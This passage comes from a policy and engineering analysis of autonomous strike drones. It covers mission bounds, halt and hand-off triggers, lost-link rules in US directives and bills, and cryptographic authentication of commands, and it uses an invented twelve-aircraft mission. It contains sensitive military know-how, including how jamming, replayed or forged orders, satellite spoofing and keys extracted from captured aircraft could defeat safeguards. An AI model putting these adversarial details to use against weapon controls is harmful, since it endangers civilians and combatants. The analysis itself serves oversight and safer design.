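Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposes a more general system of this kind in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Each weapon system would have certified ratings for how reliably it can carry out a given "program", meaning a set of permitted target classes, engagement rules and a level of autonomy. The commander would divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each and set the maximum level of autonomy allowed there for a fixed period.

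The aircraft would carry this map from launch and switch programs when they crossed a cell boundary or when a period began or ended. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably rated aircraft could attack a defined class of targets by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only aircraft with a higher rating could do so, and the others would need direct human control. Once a cell's period expired, an aircraft would drop to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new designation.

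Carey argues that approving each strike is no longer practical in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the links and operators face more targets than they can properly review. The aircraft can follow the map without a link because it can estimate its position and the time with its own instruments. The map also gives investigators a specific decision to examine, with a named author and a time. Armed forces already control fire by place and time, for instance with no-fire areas and "kill boxes", grid squares that they activate and deactivate on a schedule.

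He rejects the simpler alternative of choosing one program for the whole mission. Commanders of warships with the Aegis combat system do something like this when they select among preset doctrines. But a drone on a single flight may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty ground. A program cautious enough for the village would waste most of the drone's autonomy elsewhere, and changing it in flight would require the link that the enemy is jamming.

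The map's main weakness is that it goes out of date, and Carey accepts that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work". At the traffic rate assumed above, there is a 70% chance that at least one civilian vehicle will enter an initially empty 4 km² cell within half an hour. The jamming that makes the map attractive would also stop anyone from correcting the aircraft's copy.

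Smaller cells and shorter periods would help, but they require more decisions. Covering 100 km² in cells of 1 km², each open for 7.5 minutes before someone renews it, would take 800 decisions an hour. Carey would welcome AI-drafted maps once AI classifies cells better than people do. But a commander who approved 800 of the AI's suggestions an hour would be signing off a machine's judgment. Carey makes the same objection to approving individual strikes. He answers that commanders can choose a scale at which they have time to think. That means larger cells or longer periods, which are more likely to contain something the commander did not foresee.

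The ICRC would object to the hospital cell as well, because it wants to keep autonomous weapons out of places where civilians are present, however highly the weapons are rated.

### Building the commander's intent into software

Annett and Giordano criticize human approval for a different reason. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that by the time a system asks someone to approve a strike, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving few real options. They say asking at every earlier step would be too slow, so they would instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape all the software's decisions from the start. This is a marked change from their 2025 essay, which defended human approval.

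The SYNTHComm model treats a system's behaviour as a signal made up of many frequencies. Slow components include the commander's intent and policy limits, while fast ones include reactions to a sudden threat. A weighting function adjusts these components much as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble, preserving the slow ones and weakening or strengthening the fast ones according to priorities, risk and conditions.

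The essay presents a concept without test results and does not explain how an engineer would assign a frequency to a commander's intent. A more basic problem is that other factors can outweigh a restriction expressed as a weight. Suppose the software gives a strike on a radar vehicle 10 points, subtracts 4 if the vehicle is outside the authorised area, and attacks anything that scores above zero. A vehicle just outside the area scores 6, so the aircraft attacks it, whereas a hard limit would prevent the attack regardless of the score.

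Annett and Giordano include constraints alongside the weights. But they also plan to use fuzzy logic, in which authority varies by degrees, and they do not specify which limits would remain absolute. Weights are better suited to choosing among actions that hard limits allow, for example when deciding which of two radar vehicles inside the area to attack first.

The same distinction applies to a suggestion by David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. As Carey describes it, commanders would assign weights to a checklist drawn from the law of war, and the system would log the weights so that investigators could hold the commander accountable. Weighing makes some sense for proportionality, which requires comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage, but not for the ban on attacking civilians, which no military advantage can outweigh.

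### How bounds fail

An order to attack a specific group of targets should give the sighting an expiry time, because the targets may move before the weapons arrive. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. In 20 minutes, a tank moving at 30 km/h could travel 10 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 km². A swarm that attacks any tank of the right model inside that circle is in effect attacking a type of target, not the specific formation named in the order.

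Another failure comes from enforcing a measurable stand-in for what the commander cares about. A profile based on radar emissions would miss an enemy radar that its crew had switched off, and could match a civilian radar at an airport. Area and time limits are also stand-ins. The commander wants to avoid civilians, and chooses an empty 4 km² area because an aircraft can measure its position more easily than it can detect people. If a road closure then diverts traffic through the area, the aircraft could kill civilians while staying within both limits.

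Navigation errors shift the boundary that the aircraft actually follows. Without satellite signals, an aircraft can estimate its position from its own motion, but the error grows over time. If the 4 km² area is a square with 2 km sides and the estimate may be wrong by up to 100 metres, the aircraft has to treat every side as 100 metres further in to be sure of staying inside. That leaves 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 km². An error of up to 300 metres leaves 1.96 km², less than half the area. Smaller cells lose a larger share of their area, and a 100-metre margin removes 36% of a 1 km² square cell. Uncertainty about the target's position requires a further margin.

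Carey would not certify an aircraft to act autonomously in a cell if its position were too uncertain for that cell. This works for drift, which engineers can measure in advance, but less well against an enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals, because the aircraft may then calculate a small error while being far from its calculated position. Read literally, the HALO Act's ban on a system modifying its own scope would stop an aircraft from shrinking its area as the error grew, so the order should authorise such reductions beforehand.

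Finally, some limits are too wide to constrain anything. A 60-minute limit has no effect on an aircraft with fuel for 40 minutes. An order to attack "any armored vehicle" could cover 400 km² for 24 hours. Tan gives that class as an example of one that is probably too broad for a semi-autonomous weapon. The order would still specify a target, an area and a time, and the directive sets no maximum for any of them. At the assumed traffic rate, 5,760 civilian vehicles would enter the area in those 24 hours. The ICRC (2022) offered a better standard by calling for limits on duration, area and scale that are tight enough to allow human judgment about a specific attack.

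### What a reviewer should find in the mission order

Each limit should be specific enough for someone to check afterwards whether the system obeyed it. "Radar vehicles in the northern sector this morning" is not. For the twelve aircraft, the order should include:

- the version of the target profile, and the objects that testers found it could confuse with a radar vehicle
- for any specific target group, its members, the place and time of the last sighting, and when that sighting expires
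- the coordinates of the area, the start and end times, and the margin for navigation error
- the maximum number of strikes for the whole group, and each aircraft's share if it loses contact
- the actions that each mode allows, with hard limits listed separately from weights
- the evidence that civilians are absent, how old it is, and how quickly they might return
- the name of the person who set each limit, and of anyone who may widen it

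The order should also specify what the aircraft do when they reach each limit, and it needs a signature that they can verify. The reviewer can then ask the commander to describe a plausible attack that each limit would prevent. If the commander cannot think of one for a given limit, that limit is probably too wide.

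## Setting halt and hand-off triggers

Halt and hand-off triggers put the limits in a mission order into effect by making the weapon detect and react to them. Each trigger specifies a condition to monitor, a threshold at which to react, and a state to enter. For example, one of the twelve aircraft might monitor its distance from the edge of the 4 km² area (the condition), react at 100 metres (the threshold), then hold fire and turn back (the state).

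The trigger "stop if the link fails" is incomplete unless it also specifies how many seconds of silence count as a failure and whether an aircraft that stops should circle, fly home or disarm its weapon.

The Department of Defense directive also lets designers choose between a halt and a hand-off, because it requires a system to either terminate an engagement or get operator input. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the rule is now broader. The 2012 version required only a time limit, and the 2023 version added a limit on area. The 2023 version also softened the standard of proof. Testing and training once had to "ensure" this behaviour and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" in it.

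The HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would remove most of the designers' choice. A weapon that could not keep to its parameters would have to terminate the engagement until an operator and a commander had assessed what went wrong and recommended changes. Their assessment could easily outlast a 30-minute search mission.

### Conditions and safe states

The table shows how the main conditions might apply to the twelve aircraft. All the thresholds are invented.

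| Condition | Threshold | State |
|---|---|---|
| A bound reached | 100 metres from the edge, or 29 minutes elapsed | Hold fire and leave the area |
| Low confidence or conflicting sensors | Confidence score below 0.95, or camera and radar disagree | Keep tracking and ask the supervisor |
| Civilians detected | A person or civilian vehicle within 450 metres of the target | Hold fire and ask the supervisor |
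| Link lost | No valid message for five seconds | Hold fire and loiter, then return after three minutes |
| Navigation lost | Estimated position error above 100 metres | Hold fire and fly a preset heading home |
| Internal fault | The weapon-release circuit fails a self-test | Disarm and return |
| A human order | One stop order that the aircraft can verify | Hold fire at once |

No single fallback state is safe in every situation. Holding fire is safe for an aircraft hunting radar vehicles, but a Phalanx that holds fire lets the incoming missile through. An aircraft that loiters burns fuel and gives enemy gunners more time to hit it. If it flies home with a live weapon, it endangers its own troops along the way. If it disarms permanently, it cannot resume the mission after a false alarm.

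Two triggers can also activate at once. If the link fails in the last minute of the search, the lost-link trigger requires the aircraft to loiter and the time trigger requires it to leave. Both require it to hold fire, so they conflict only over where to fly, and the aircraft needs a ranking of the triggers to decide. Designers can avoid much of this confusion by setting the weapon's state separately from the flight state and letting the most restrictive trigger govern the weapon.

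An autonomous weapon needs a separate rule for resuming an attack after a halt. An aircraft whose confidence in a target wavers between 0.94 and 0.96 could switch between holding and attacking several times a second if 0.95 is the threshold for both stopping and resuming. Requiring higher confidence to resume, such as 0.98 for ten seconds, prevents this. If an internal fault or a human order caused the halt, only a person should be able to restart the attack. The directive does not specify who may restart a terminated engagement.

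A "state transition matrix" describes how a system can move from one operating state to another. A reviewer can search it for any path that leads from a halted state back to an attacking one without a person's involvement. A change to the matrix may require operational testing of the whole system again. Lowering a threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 adds no state or path, so a program office might make that change without repeating the tests, even though it would change what the aircraft attack.

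### Grading the response by the stakes

In an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, Burak Oktenli would tie a system's freedom to act to what its next action could harm, because doubt about a vehicle matters far more when an aircraft is about to bomb it than when it is about to photograph it again. The operator would see four possible outcomes: "act, hand to a human, hold, or abort".

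In the invented mission, an aircraft could move or take another picture by itself, because a mistake would do little harm. Before a strike, it would hand the decision to the supervisor and hold for a fixed time. If no authorisation arrived in that time, it would abort. Every hand-off trigger therefore needs a halt that takes effect if nobody answers.

Oktenli reports no trials of his proposed design, but his reasons for where to put the triggers are persuasive. He wants the binding check outside the AI system, at the point of action, and preferably anchored in hardware that the system does not control, because an enemy who can manipulate a model's inputs can often manipulate the limits built into it too.

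Separation also helps against ordinary mistakes. If one program misidentifies a lorry as a radar vehicle and scores its own confidence at 0.99, a low-confidence trigger won't fire. A trigger based on a clock or a second kind of sensor is less likely to fail at the same moment and for the same reason.

A trigger that checks each action in isolation can miss a harmful sequence, as Oktenli warns. For example, suppose a civilian lorry has a 1% chance of scoring above the 0.95 threshold on any one look. Each look is harmless by itself, but if the looks are independent, an aircraft that takes 20 has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% chance of getting at least one score above the threshold. The trigger should judge all the looks together, because an aircraft that can keep looking until one score passes will eventually attack something it should not.

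### Why most halts can be false

Triggers that depend on recognising things, such as civilians or the wrong kind of vehicle, give many false alarms even when they work well, whereas a time limit almost never gives one.

Suppose the aircraft propose 10,000 engagements over a long campaign, and 50 of these are out of bounds. Suppose also that a trigger catches 95% of the 50 and is wrongly set off by 2% of the other 9,950.

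- It correctly stops 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 engagements, or about 47.
- It misses the remaining 2 or 3.
- It raises 0.02 × 9,950 = 199 false halts.

Roughly four in five halts are therefore false (about 199 of 246). The trigger errs on few engagements, but legitimate engagements are so common that wrongly halting 2% of them produces far more halts than correctly stopping nearly all the bad ones.

To the crew, the machine is usually wrong when it interrupts, and some of the false halts will have let a radar vehicle escape. The two or three missed engagements are much harder to notice, especially if nobody inspects the site afterwards, so the crew sees far more evidence for loosening the threshold than for keeping it. The directive partly supports the crew, since it specifies that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

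The next table shows how four trigger settings might perform on the same 10,000 engagements. The catch rates and false-halt rates are again assumptions.

| Setting | Catch rate | False-halt rate | Missed | False halts | Share of halts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 99% | 10% | 0.5 | 995 | 95% |
| Strict | 95% | 2% | 2.5 | 199 | 81% |
| Loose | 80% | 0.5% | 10 | 50 | 55% |
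| Very loose | 60% | 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 25% |

Crews would probably prefer the very loose setting because three-quarters of its halts are correct, but it lets through eight times as many out-of-bounds engagements as the strict setting.

A commander can choose a setting by comparing how many false halts each looser setting avoids for every extra bad engagement it allows. Moving from very strict to strict avoids 796 false halts and allows two more bad engagements, or 398 false halts avoided for each. Moving from strict to loose avoids only about 20 for each, and the last step avoids about four. If the commander thinks one bad engagement is as harmful as 100 false halts, only the first step is worth taking, so the strict setting is right. In missile defence, where a single false halt could lead to a ship being sunk, the same calculation would favour a looser setting.

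The share of false halts also depends on where the aircraft fly. If 500 of the 10,000 proposed engagements were out of bounds, the strict trigger would raise 190 false halts and 475 correct ones, so only 29% would be false. It would also miss 25 out-of-bounds engagements instead of two or three, so crews would trust the trigger more where it let more bad strikes through. A unit that loosened the threshold in a quiet area and kept it after moving to a crowded one would be using the wrong setting. A reviewer should therefore ask for catch rates and false-halt rates from tests with known out-of-bounds cases, because crews' complaints mostly reflect how rare those cases are.

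Requiring two sensors to agree before a halt could reduce false halts, but the benefit depends on the sensors erring independently, which they rarely do. If they did, and each had the strict trigger's error rates, the pair would raise only about four false halts, while missed engagements would rise from two or three to about five. In practice, smoke can blind a camera and a thermal imager together, and a well-built enemy decoy will fool both.

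Another option is to hand the doubtful cases to a person instead of halting. At the 11 seconds per target assumed earlier for assessment and decision, 246 cases would take about 45 minutes, spread over the whole campaign. That is a small workload, but the method depends on the person staying alert. If habit led the supervisor to approve 30% of the 47 genuine problems, about 14 more bad strikes would go ahead, for a total of roughly 17, compared with ten under the loose trigger with no human checking.

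### After the weapon leaves the aircraft

A trigger that activates after release helps only if the weapon can still turn away, and even a guided weapon can't do so past some point in its final approach. According to Tan, operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a small aircraft that circles until it dives on a target), kept control for most of the flight but gave up control at the final dive.

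Thresholds therefore have to allow for what may change before impact. Suppose the order forbids a strike with civilians within 100 metres of the target, and the bomb takes 25 seconds to fall. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 350 metres in that time. To be confident that no such car will be within 100 metres at impact, the aircraft has to find none within about 450 metres at release, the figure in the first table.

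If the weapon could divert until three seconds before impact, the last check would need to cover a radius of only about 140 metres. The aircraft could then make some strikes it would otherwise have to refuse. This works only if a sensor monitors the surroundings throughout the descent and the weapon has a harmless place to divert to.

### What happens when the link fails

The most disputed trigger is the one for a lost link, because an enemy can set it off deliberately.

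The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they could attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected. Without such a rule, jamming could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one in mid-flight.

The 2023 version has no equivalent clause. Scharre does not mention its removal in his annotations, which cover only the changes he considered most significant. The removal may matter little for semi-autonomous weapons, because a weapon designed to pick its own targets whenever its link failed would have an autonomous mode and would need senior approval for it.

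The old clause did not cover autonomous weapons, and the 2023 text leaves a gap for them. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that programs have to guard against, but its rule to terminate or ask an operator applies when a weapon can't stay within the mission's limits, not when it loses its link. If senior officials approved the design, the twelve aircraft could lose contact in the tenth minute and keep attacking until the thirtieth, as long as they stayed within their other limits. A commander who wants them to stop when they lose contact has to put that in the order.

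Another 2023 change made the communications link more important for some defensive weapons. As Scharre explains, the old exemption from senior review applied to supervised guns with people on site, who could shut down a malfunctioning gun by hand. The new exemption also covers guns that a crew supervises remotely over a network. If the network fails, an order to stop may not reach the gun.

The U.S. Senate's HALO Act would restore the 2012 rule and extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. The Act has no exception for defence, so if an enemy jammed an uncrewed ship's link, the gun protecting the ship could not fire at incoming missiles unless an operator had already selected those missiles as targets.

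The bill's wording is also ambiguous. It bars a cut-off weapon from attacking "individual targets, specific target groups, or general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has previously selected. On a strict reading, the twelve aircraft would have nothing to attack. But a program office could argue that the commander did select a type of target, mobile radar vehicles, and that the strict reading makes the words about classes and types redundant, since attacking a type of target means attacking individual members of it. This looser reading would defeat much of the clause's purpose, and the drafters could rule it out by deleting the words about classes and types.

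The bill also does not define "degraded". It is unclear whether the term covers an aircraft that can still receive orders but cannot send back video, which would leave the supervisor able to stop it but unable to see why they should. A program office could also count a link as degraded only after ten minutes of silence, and then report that it almost never failed.

Senator Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate would instead require "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when an enemy jams, spoofs or attacks an autonomous system, or when the system degrades. But an operator cannot take manual control of an uncrewed aircraft if jamming has cut the link to it. Manual control makes sense if the enemy is feeding the aircraft false satellite signals while its radio still works, or if a crew is aboard. The bill does not specify what a jammed, uncrewed aircraft should do if the operator cannot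 take over. The qualifications that weaken the bill's other design requirements also apply to this one.

The Senate committee's June draft of the defense bill included this provision, while the House committee's version, according to the Arms Control Association, would require the Pentagon to update its own policy and give it more freedom over the details. The revision that the White House ordered could also restore the lost-link rule or leave it out. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary that he was concerned about a rapid update, and asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that reduced human judgment or shortened testing.

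### The argument from Ukraine

In Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions, operators on both sides constantly lose their links to jamming. CSIS calls the link the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems because most become "scrap" when they lose it, and crash or drift away. An enemy who knew that all twelve aircraft stopped attacking after five seconds without a signal could halt the attack by jamming them, without shooting any down. Jamming for 20 of the 30 minutes would remove two-thirds of their time to strike. The Congressional Research Service cites this vulnerability as a reason for military interest in autonomous weapons, which could work where an enemy has cut communications.

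Ukrainian manufacturers have responded with "last mile" autonomy, which takes over for the end of an attack. One manufacturer, TAF Drones, sells a module that it says can hit a target precisely after communications fail, even if the target is moving. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of backup from weapons that always make the final choice of target themselves, within limits that people set beforehand. It calls the backup a "fail-safe", meaning that the mission can still succeed. In Kelly's bill, the same word means that a person can take control, and safety engineers generally use it for a system that fails into a harmless state. A reviewer who sees "fail-safe on link loss" in a specification should ask which of these three meanings applies.

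Last-mile autonomy does not have to include a search for new targets. In Tan's account, the Switchblade 600 pursued a target its operator had already selected, even after the link failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight after losing the signal, use their cameras to rank targets, and detonate on impact. Both the 2012 rule and the HALO Act would allow a jammed weapon to finish an attack on a target a person had chosen.

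The Ukrainian experience is therefore a strong argument against a weapon that aborts its mission whenever it loses contact, but a much weaker one against the HALO Act. The remaining dispute is whether a weapon that has lost contact may search for targets that nobody has chosen.

Some weapons may already do this. Tan cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator. CSIS says nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but CSIS also describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection, though the manufacturer disputes that they were fully autonomous. Israel's Harpy has been able to hunt radar emitters since the early 1990s, long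 before modern AI.

The twelve aircraft have a purpose similar to the Harpy's. They are the hard case for the compromise because nobody can choose their targets beforehand. Under a strict lost-link rule, jamming would stop their attacks until contact returned, except on vehicles the supervisor had already picked out. The commander might accept that, or send another aircraft to relay the signal. Letting them continue is most defensible when the targets are military by nature, someone has just confirmed that no civilians are in the area, and only a few minutes remain. Even then, the commander should make that decision before launch, because a manufacturer's default setting involves no judgment about the particular mission.

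"Already chosen" also needs a limit. Suppose a jammed aircraft is following a selected vehicle that disappears behind a building for ten seconds. At 30 km/h the vehicle can travel 83 metres in that time, and the next vehicle the camera finds may be a different one. If the aircraft attacks it because it looks similar, the software has selected a new target. The lost-link trigger should therefore be paired with one that halts the attack if the aircraft loses sight of its target for more than a set time. The trigger for civilians should also stay active, because nobody can call off the strike over the jammed link if a bus pulls up.

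These safeguards depend on how well the software recognises its target. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock onto fixed targets in an emergency without its operator, using software trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals less than ten hours of film, and question whether that is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because 800,000 well-chosen stills can show far more variety than ten hours of continuous footage. Neither number measures how often the missile picks the wrong object, which a reviewer needs to know before letting it finish an attack alone.

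### Hand-offs that arrive too late

A hand-off trigger works only if somebody has time to decide. In the earlier example, the supervisor's answer took 18 seconds to take effect. If an aircraft first reports uncertainty six seconds before release, it cannot get a considered answer in time. Designers should make the aircraft halt without asking whenever less time remains than a person needs.

Aircraft also tend to become uncertain at the same time. A bank of cloud could lower the confidence scores of all twelve at once and send the supervisor twelve requests. With the earlier figures, only the first four answers would take effect within a minute, so if each aircraft waited 60 seconds and then aborted, eight would abort before receiving an answer. If the cause were jamming, none of the requests would get through.

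A request that arrives in time can still fail for lack of context. Suppose the supervisor sees a grainy picture and the words "low confidence". They don't know that the camera detected a radar antenna while the radio receiver detected no signal, or that this was the aircraft's fourteenth look at the same vehicle. They can only judge the picture again, with less information than the software had. A useful request would show:

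- which trigger fired, and by how much the reading missed the threshold
- what each sensor found, and how old its data is
- how much time is left
- what the aircraft will do if nobody answers

The Department of Defense directive calls for displays that make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Kelly's bill would require that operators get enough information about the weapon's status and decision logic to understand and control it, and the HALO Act would add real-time or near-real-time feedback on data quality. None of the three requires the display to show how long the operator has to answer.

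The time a supervisor has to answer is likely to shrink. Wood and colleagues expect that as combat speeds up, people may come to see the human as a bottleneck, which would create pressure to reduce human input. If a program office cut the window from 60 seconds to 15, the supervisor's 18-second answer would always arrive too late, and the aircraft would take its default action after every hand-off.

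## Authenticating commands and deciding who may give them

An aircraft meant to hold fire on a verified stop order needs a way to check that the order is authentic. Directive 3000.09 leaves the method to engineers, who can use the same kinds of cryptography that protect software updates and bank transfers.

### What the aircraft checks

Suppose the supervisor orders aircraft 7 to leave the northern half of the search area. Along with the order, the console's message gives the mission, the aircraft, a sequence number and an expiry time. Naming the aircraft prevents an enemy from redirecting the order to aircraft 8. Aircraft 7 obeys only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

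1. Did someone with the right key produce exactly this message (origin and integrity)?
2. Is the order new and still current (freshness)?
3. May this sender give this order (authority)?

One way to answer the first question is a message authentication code (MAC). The console and the aircraft share a secret key, and the console uses it to compute a short string of bits, called a tag, which it sends with the message. The aircraft repeats the computation on the message it received and compares the result with the tag it received. If an enemy changed "northern" to "southern", the two would almost certainly differ, and nobody can compute the right tag without the key.

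A digital signature does the same job as a message authentication code (MAC), but with a pair of keys. The console signs each command with a private key, and the aircraft checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. MACs are shorter and faster, but anyone able to check a MAC can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key.

A valid tag does not show when the supervisor sent the order. An enemy could record a genuine order to resume attacking and transmit it again the next day. A counter prevents this. Once the aircraft has accepted order 418, it rejects 418 and every lower number. It has to store the count through a power failure, because if it restarted at zero it would accept old orders again.

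A counter does not block a delayed order that the aircraft has not received before. Suppose an enemy records an order to resume in the twelfth minute while jamming the aircraft's reception, then transmits the recording in the twenty-fifth. The order's number is still new to the aircraft, so it passes the counter check. The aircraft can reject the order using its expiry time, provided the aircraft's clock is right. If the link works in both directions, the aircraft can instead send a random number and accept only a reply that includes it, which needs no clock but takes an extra round trip.

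Even a fresh and genuine order can come from someone without the authority to give it. A technician's laptop may hold a valid key for running self-tests, but the aircraft should refuse an attack order authenticated with that key. The aircraft therefore needs a list of what each key may authorise, and the commander should sign it.

Encryption alone does not authenticate an order. It hides the contents, but with some common methods, an attacker who flips one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted order, even without reading it. An enemy can also resend an old encrypted order unchanged. Good designs therefore combine encryption with authentication. Neither stops jamming. If jamming blocks an order, the aircraft's lost-link trigger determines what it does.

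### How long the tag should be

An enemy without the key can still try to guess a command's authentication tag. A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible values. An enemy who sends 1,000 guesses a second for an hour makes 3.6 million attempts and has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of getting a forged command accepted. A 48-bit tag has about 281 trillion possible values, which reduces the chance to about 1 in 80 million.

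Those figures are for one aircraft. If the enemy could send that many guesses to each of the twelve, the chance that at least one would accept a forgery would be about 1 in 100 with the 32-bit tag and 1 in 6.5 million with the 48-bit tag. The longer tag adds two bytes to each message, so there is little reason to take the higher risk for an order that could release a weapon.

If an aircraft stops accepting orders after, say, ten bad authentication tags, an enemy can cut off the supervisor by sending ten bad messages. It is safer to use a long tag, keep checking messages, and warn the supervisor that someone is guessing tags. Even a long tag doesn't help once an enemy has stolen the key.

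### One key or twelve

If all twelve aircraft share a MAC key, the supervisor can stop them with one message. But an enemy who extracts the key from a wreck can forge orders to the other eleven.

If each aircraft has a separate key, an enemy who recovers the wreck gets only the key to the crashed aircraft. But the console then has to send twelve stop orders. At 90 bytes each, they take 0.9 seconds over a slow radio link of 9,600 bits per second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for a single shared order. In the earlier veto example, the stop took effect two seconds before weapon release, so the last aircraft in the queue would still stop with a little over a second to spare.

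A compromise is to give each aircraft its own key for most orders and add a shared key that works only for stop orders. An enemy who extracted the shared key could interrupt the mission but not order an attack. With digital signatures, the aircraft carry only public keys, which an enemy can't use to forge orders, but the newest signatures are long enough to delay a stop order on a slow link.

### Signing orders before launch

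An aircraft can carry its most important orders from the start, so it doesn't need a link to receive them. Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, proposes a package that command, legal and safety representatives all sign before the mission. The package contains the limits on the system's authority, the rules of engagement in machine-readable form, and rules for reducing that authority when the system loses contact. A separate, hardened component checks each action the AI proposes against the package and blocks any that break the limits.

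The paper describes a design for sensing systems, with no working prototype. It estimates that the checks would take about 15 milliseconds per decision on a small embedded processor. About 12 of those milliseconds are projected from comparable software, including 10 for a neural network that looks for abnormal behaviour. Only the cryptographic timings start from published measurements. Even if the checks took ten times longer than estimated, the delay would be 0.15 seconds, which is negligible compared with the supervisor's 18 seconds.

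A more serious problem is that people may not know what they are signing. A legal officer is unlikely to read a file of coordinates and thresholds and will probably rely on a summary. If the summary describes a no-strike zone around a village but the file puts the zone in the wrong place, all three signatures will be valid and the aircraft will enforce the wrong limit. The signing software should therefore generate the summary and a map from the file itself. Campbell accepts that turning rules of engagement into machine-readable limits takes legal and operational judgment that nobody can automate.

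A signed package also can't account for later events, such as the arrival of a bus, while live orders can if they get through. A sensible division is to set the outer limits in the package and let a single supervisor narrow them by radio, but never widen them. Campbell's design is stricter about widening, since it requires several parties to agree to any change of policy and allows no change while the system is out of contact.

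### Which orders need the most proof

The proof an aircraft demands should depend on what a false order could do. For the invented mission, the rules might be:

| Order | Who may give it | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Any supervisor or commander on the mission | One valid tag |
| Narrow the bounds | The supervisor | One valid tag |
| Approve a strike, or resume after a halt | The supervisor | One valid tag and the aircraft's latest random number |
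| Widen the bounds | The commander and a second officer | Two keys, held on separate consoles |
| Install software | The department and the manufacturer | Two signatures, on the ground only |

Requiring a second key to widen the mission's bounds protects against someone who has stolen the commander's key. If an intruder has a 1% chance of getting into any one console, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting into both consoles that hold the keys is 1 in 10,000. The benefit disappears if both keys are on the same computer, or if one administrator can reset both passwords.

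Requiring two people also makes genuine changes harder. If each officer is reachable 90% of the time, both are reachable only 81% of the time. Giving keys to four officers and accepting any two raises that to 99.6%, but the intruder then has six pairs of consoles to try, and the risk of losing at least two consoles rises to about 1 in 1,700. For a 30-minute search, the commander may prefer the stricter rule that both of two officers must approve, since failing to widen the area usually results only in a missed target.

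Halts are different because a genuine one has to work quickly. If stopping the aircraft took two officers and an exchange of random numbers, the order would often arrive after the aircraft had released its weapon. But if the aircraft obeyed any message that read "stop", an enemy could easily end the whole attack with one transmission.

A reasonable compromise is to accept a halt with one valid tag from any of several people, with no confirmation step and more tolerance for delay. The aircraft might accept a halt up to 60 seconds old but reject a strike approval more than five seconds old. The counter should still apply to halts, or an enemy could record a genuine one and replay it repeatedly.

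If the lost-link trigger makes the aircraft hold fire after five seconds of silence, an enemy can get much the same effect by jamming as by forging a halt. A forged halt is still more useful to the enemy, because it takes one short transmission and lasts until a person orders the aircraft to resume. A jammer has to keep transmitting, which makes it easier to find.

If a gun is defending a ship, a false halt command could let a missile through, so the gun's designers might require as much proof for a remote halt as for an order to fire. The crew can have a manual switch for emergencies, which needs no cryptography but does need restricted access. An uncrewed ship has nobody to use the switch, so it is much harder to decide how much proof a remote halt should require.

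### Captured aircraft and keys nobody can recall

Some of the twelve aircraft will probably crash where an enemy can recover them. Designers can keep keys in a tamper-resistant chip that erases them if someone opens the case, but they should plan for an enemy who gets the keys out anyway. Keys that work for only one mission limit the damage.

Ordinary computer networks deal with a stolen key by publishing a notice that it is no longer valid, but an aircraft without a link can't receive the notice. If an enemy extracts a shared key ten minutes into the 30-minute search, the supervisor can send a replacement to each aircraft still in contact, protected by that aircraft's individual key. A jammed aircraft will keep accepting the old key until it expires. If the key expires when the search ends, the aircraft is exposed for 20 minutes, whereas a key valid for a week would leave it exposed for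 days.

Expiry depends on the clock, so an enemy may try to turn the clock back. Campbell would protect the clock with hardware that detects tampering and with counters that can only go up. A failed clock battery can cause the same problem, since many clocks then reset to 1970, a date before any key expires. In Campbell's design, a system whose clock reads earlier than the start of the mission must treat this as a sign of tampering and give up all autonomous authority.

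The design also reduces a system's permissions in steps after 24, 48 and 72 hours without contact. Those defaults would never affect a 30-minute mission, but the steps are adjustable, and for the twelve aircraft they would have to be minutes apart. Campbell warns that a system without protected hardware should not rely on this method for security-critical decisions, and should require human approval for anything consequential.

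A stolen supervisor's console is worse than a captured aircraft, because orders sent from it pass every authentication check. Cryptography shows which key was used but not who used it. Consoles therefore need guards, logins that expire, and someone who will notice when an order makes no sense.

### The move to quantum-resistant signatures

Much current equipment uses elliptic-curve signature schemes, in which a large enough quantum computer could work out a private key from the public key. Whoever controlled the computer could then forge the commander's signature on orders. MACs are much less exposed, because searching for a long secret key would be impractical even with a quantum computer.

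An enemy who breaks a signing key gains nothing if every aircraft has already stopped accepting it. The danger is greater for weapons that stay in service for decades with one built-in public key for checking new software. The National Security Agency's timetable for US national security systems, as Campbell summarises it, makes quantum-resistant algorithms the only option for signing software from 2030, or from 2033 for constrained devices.

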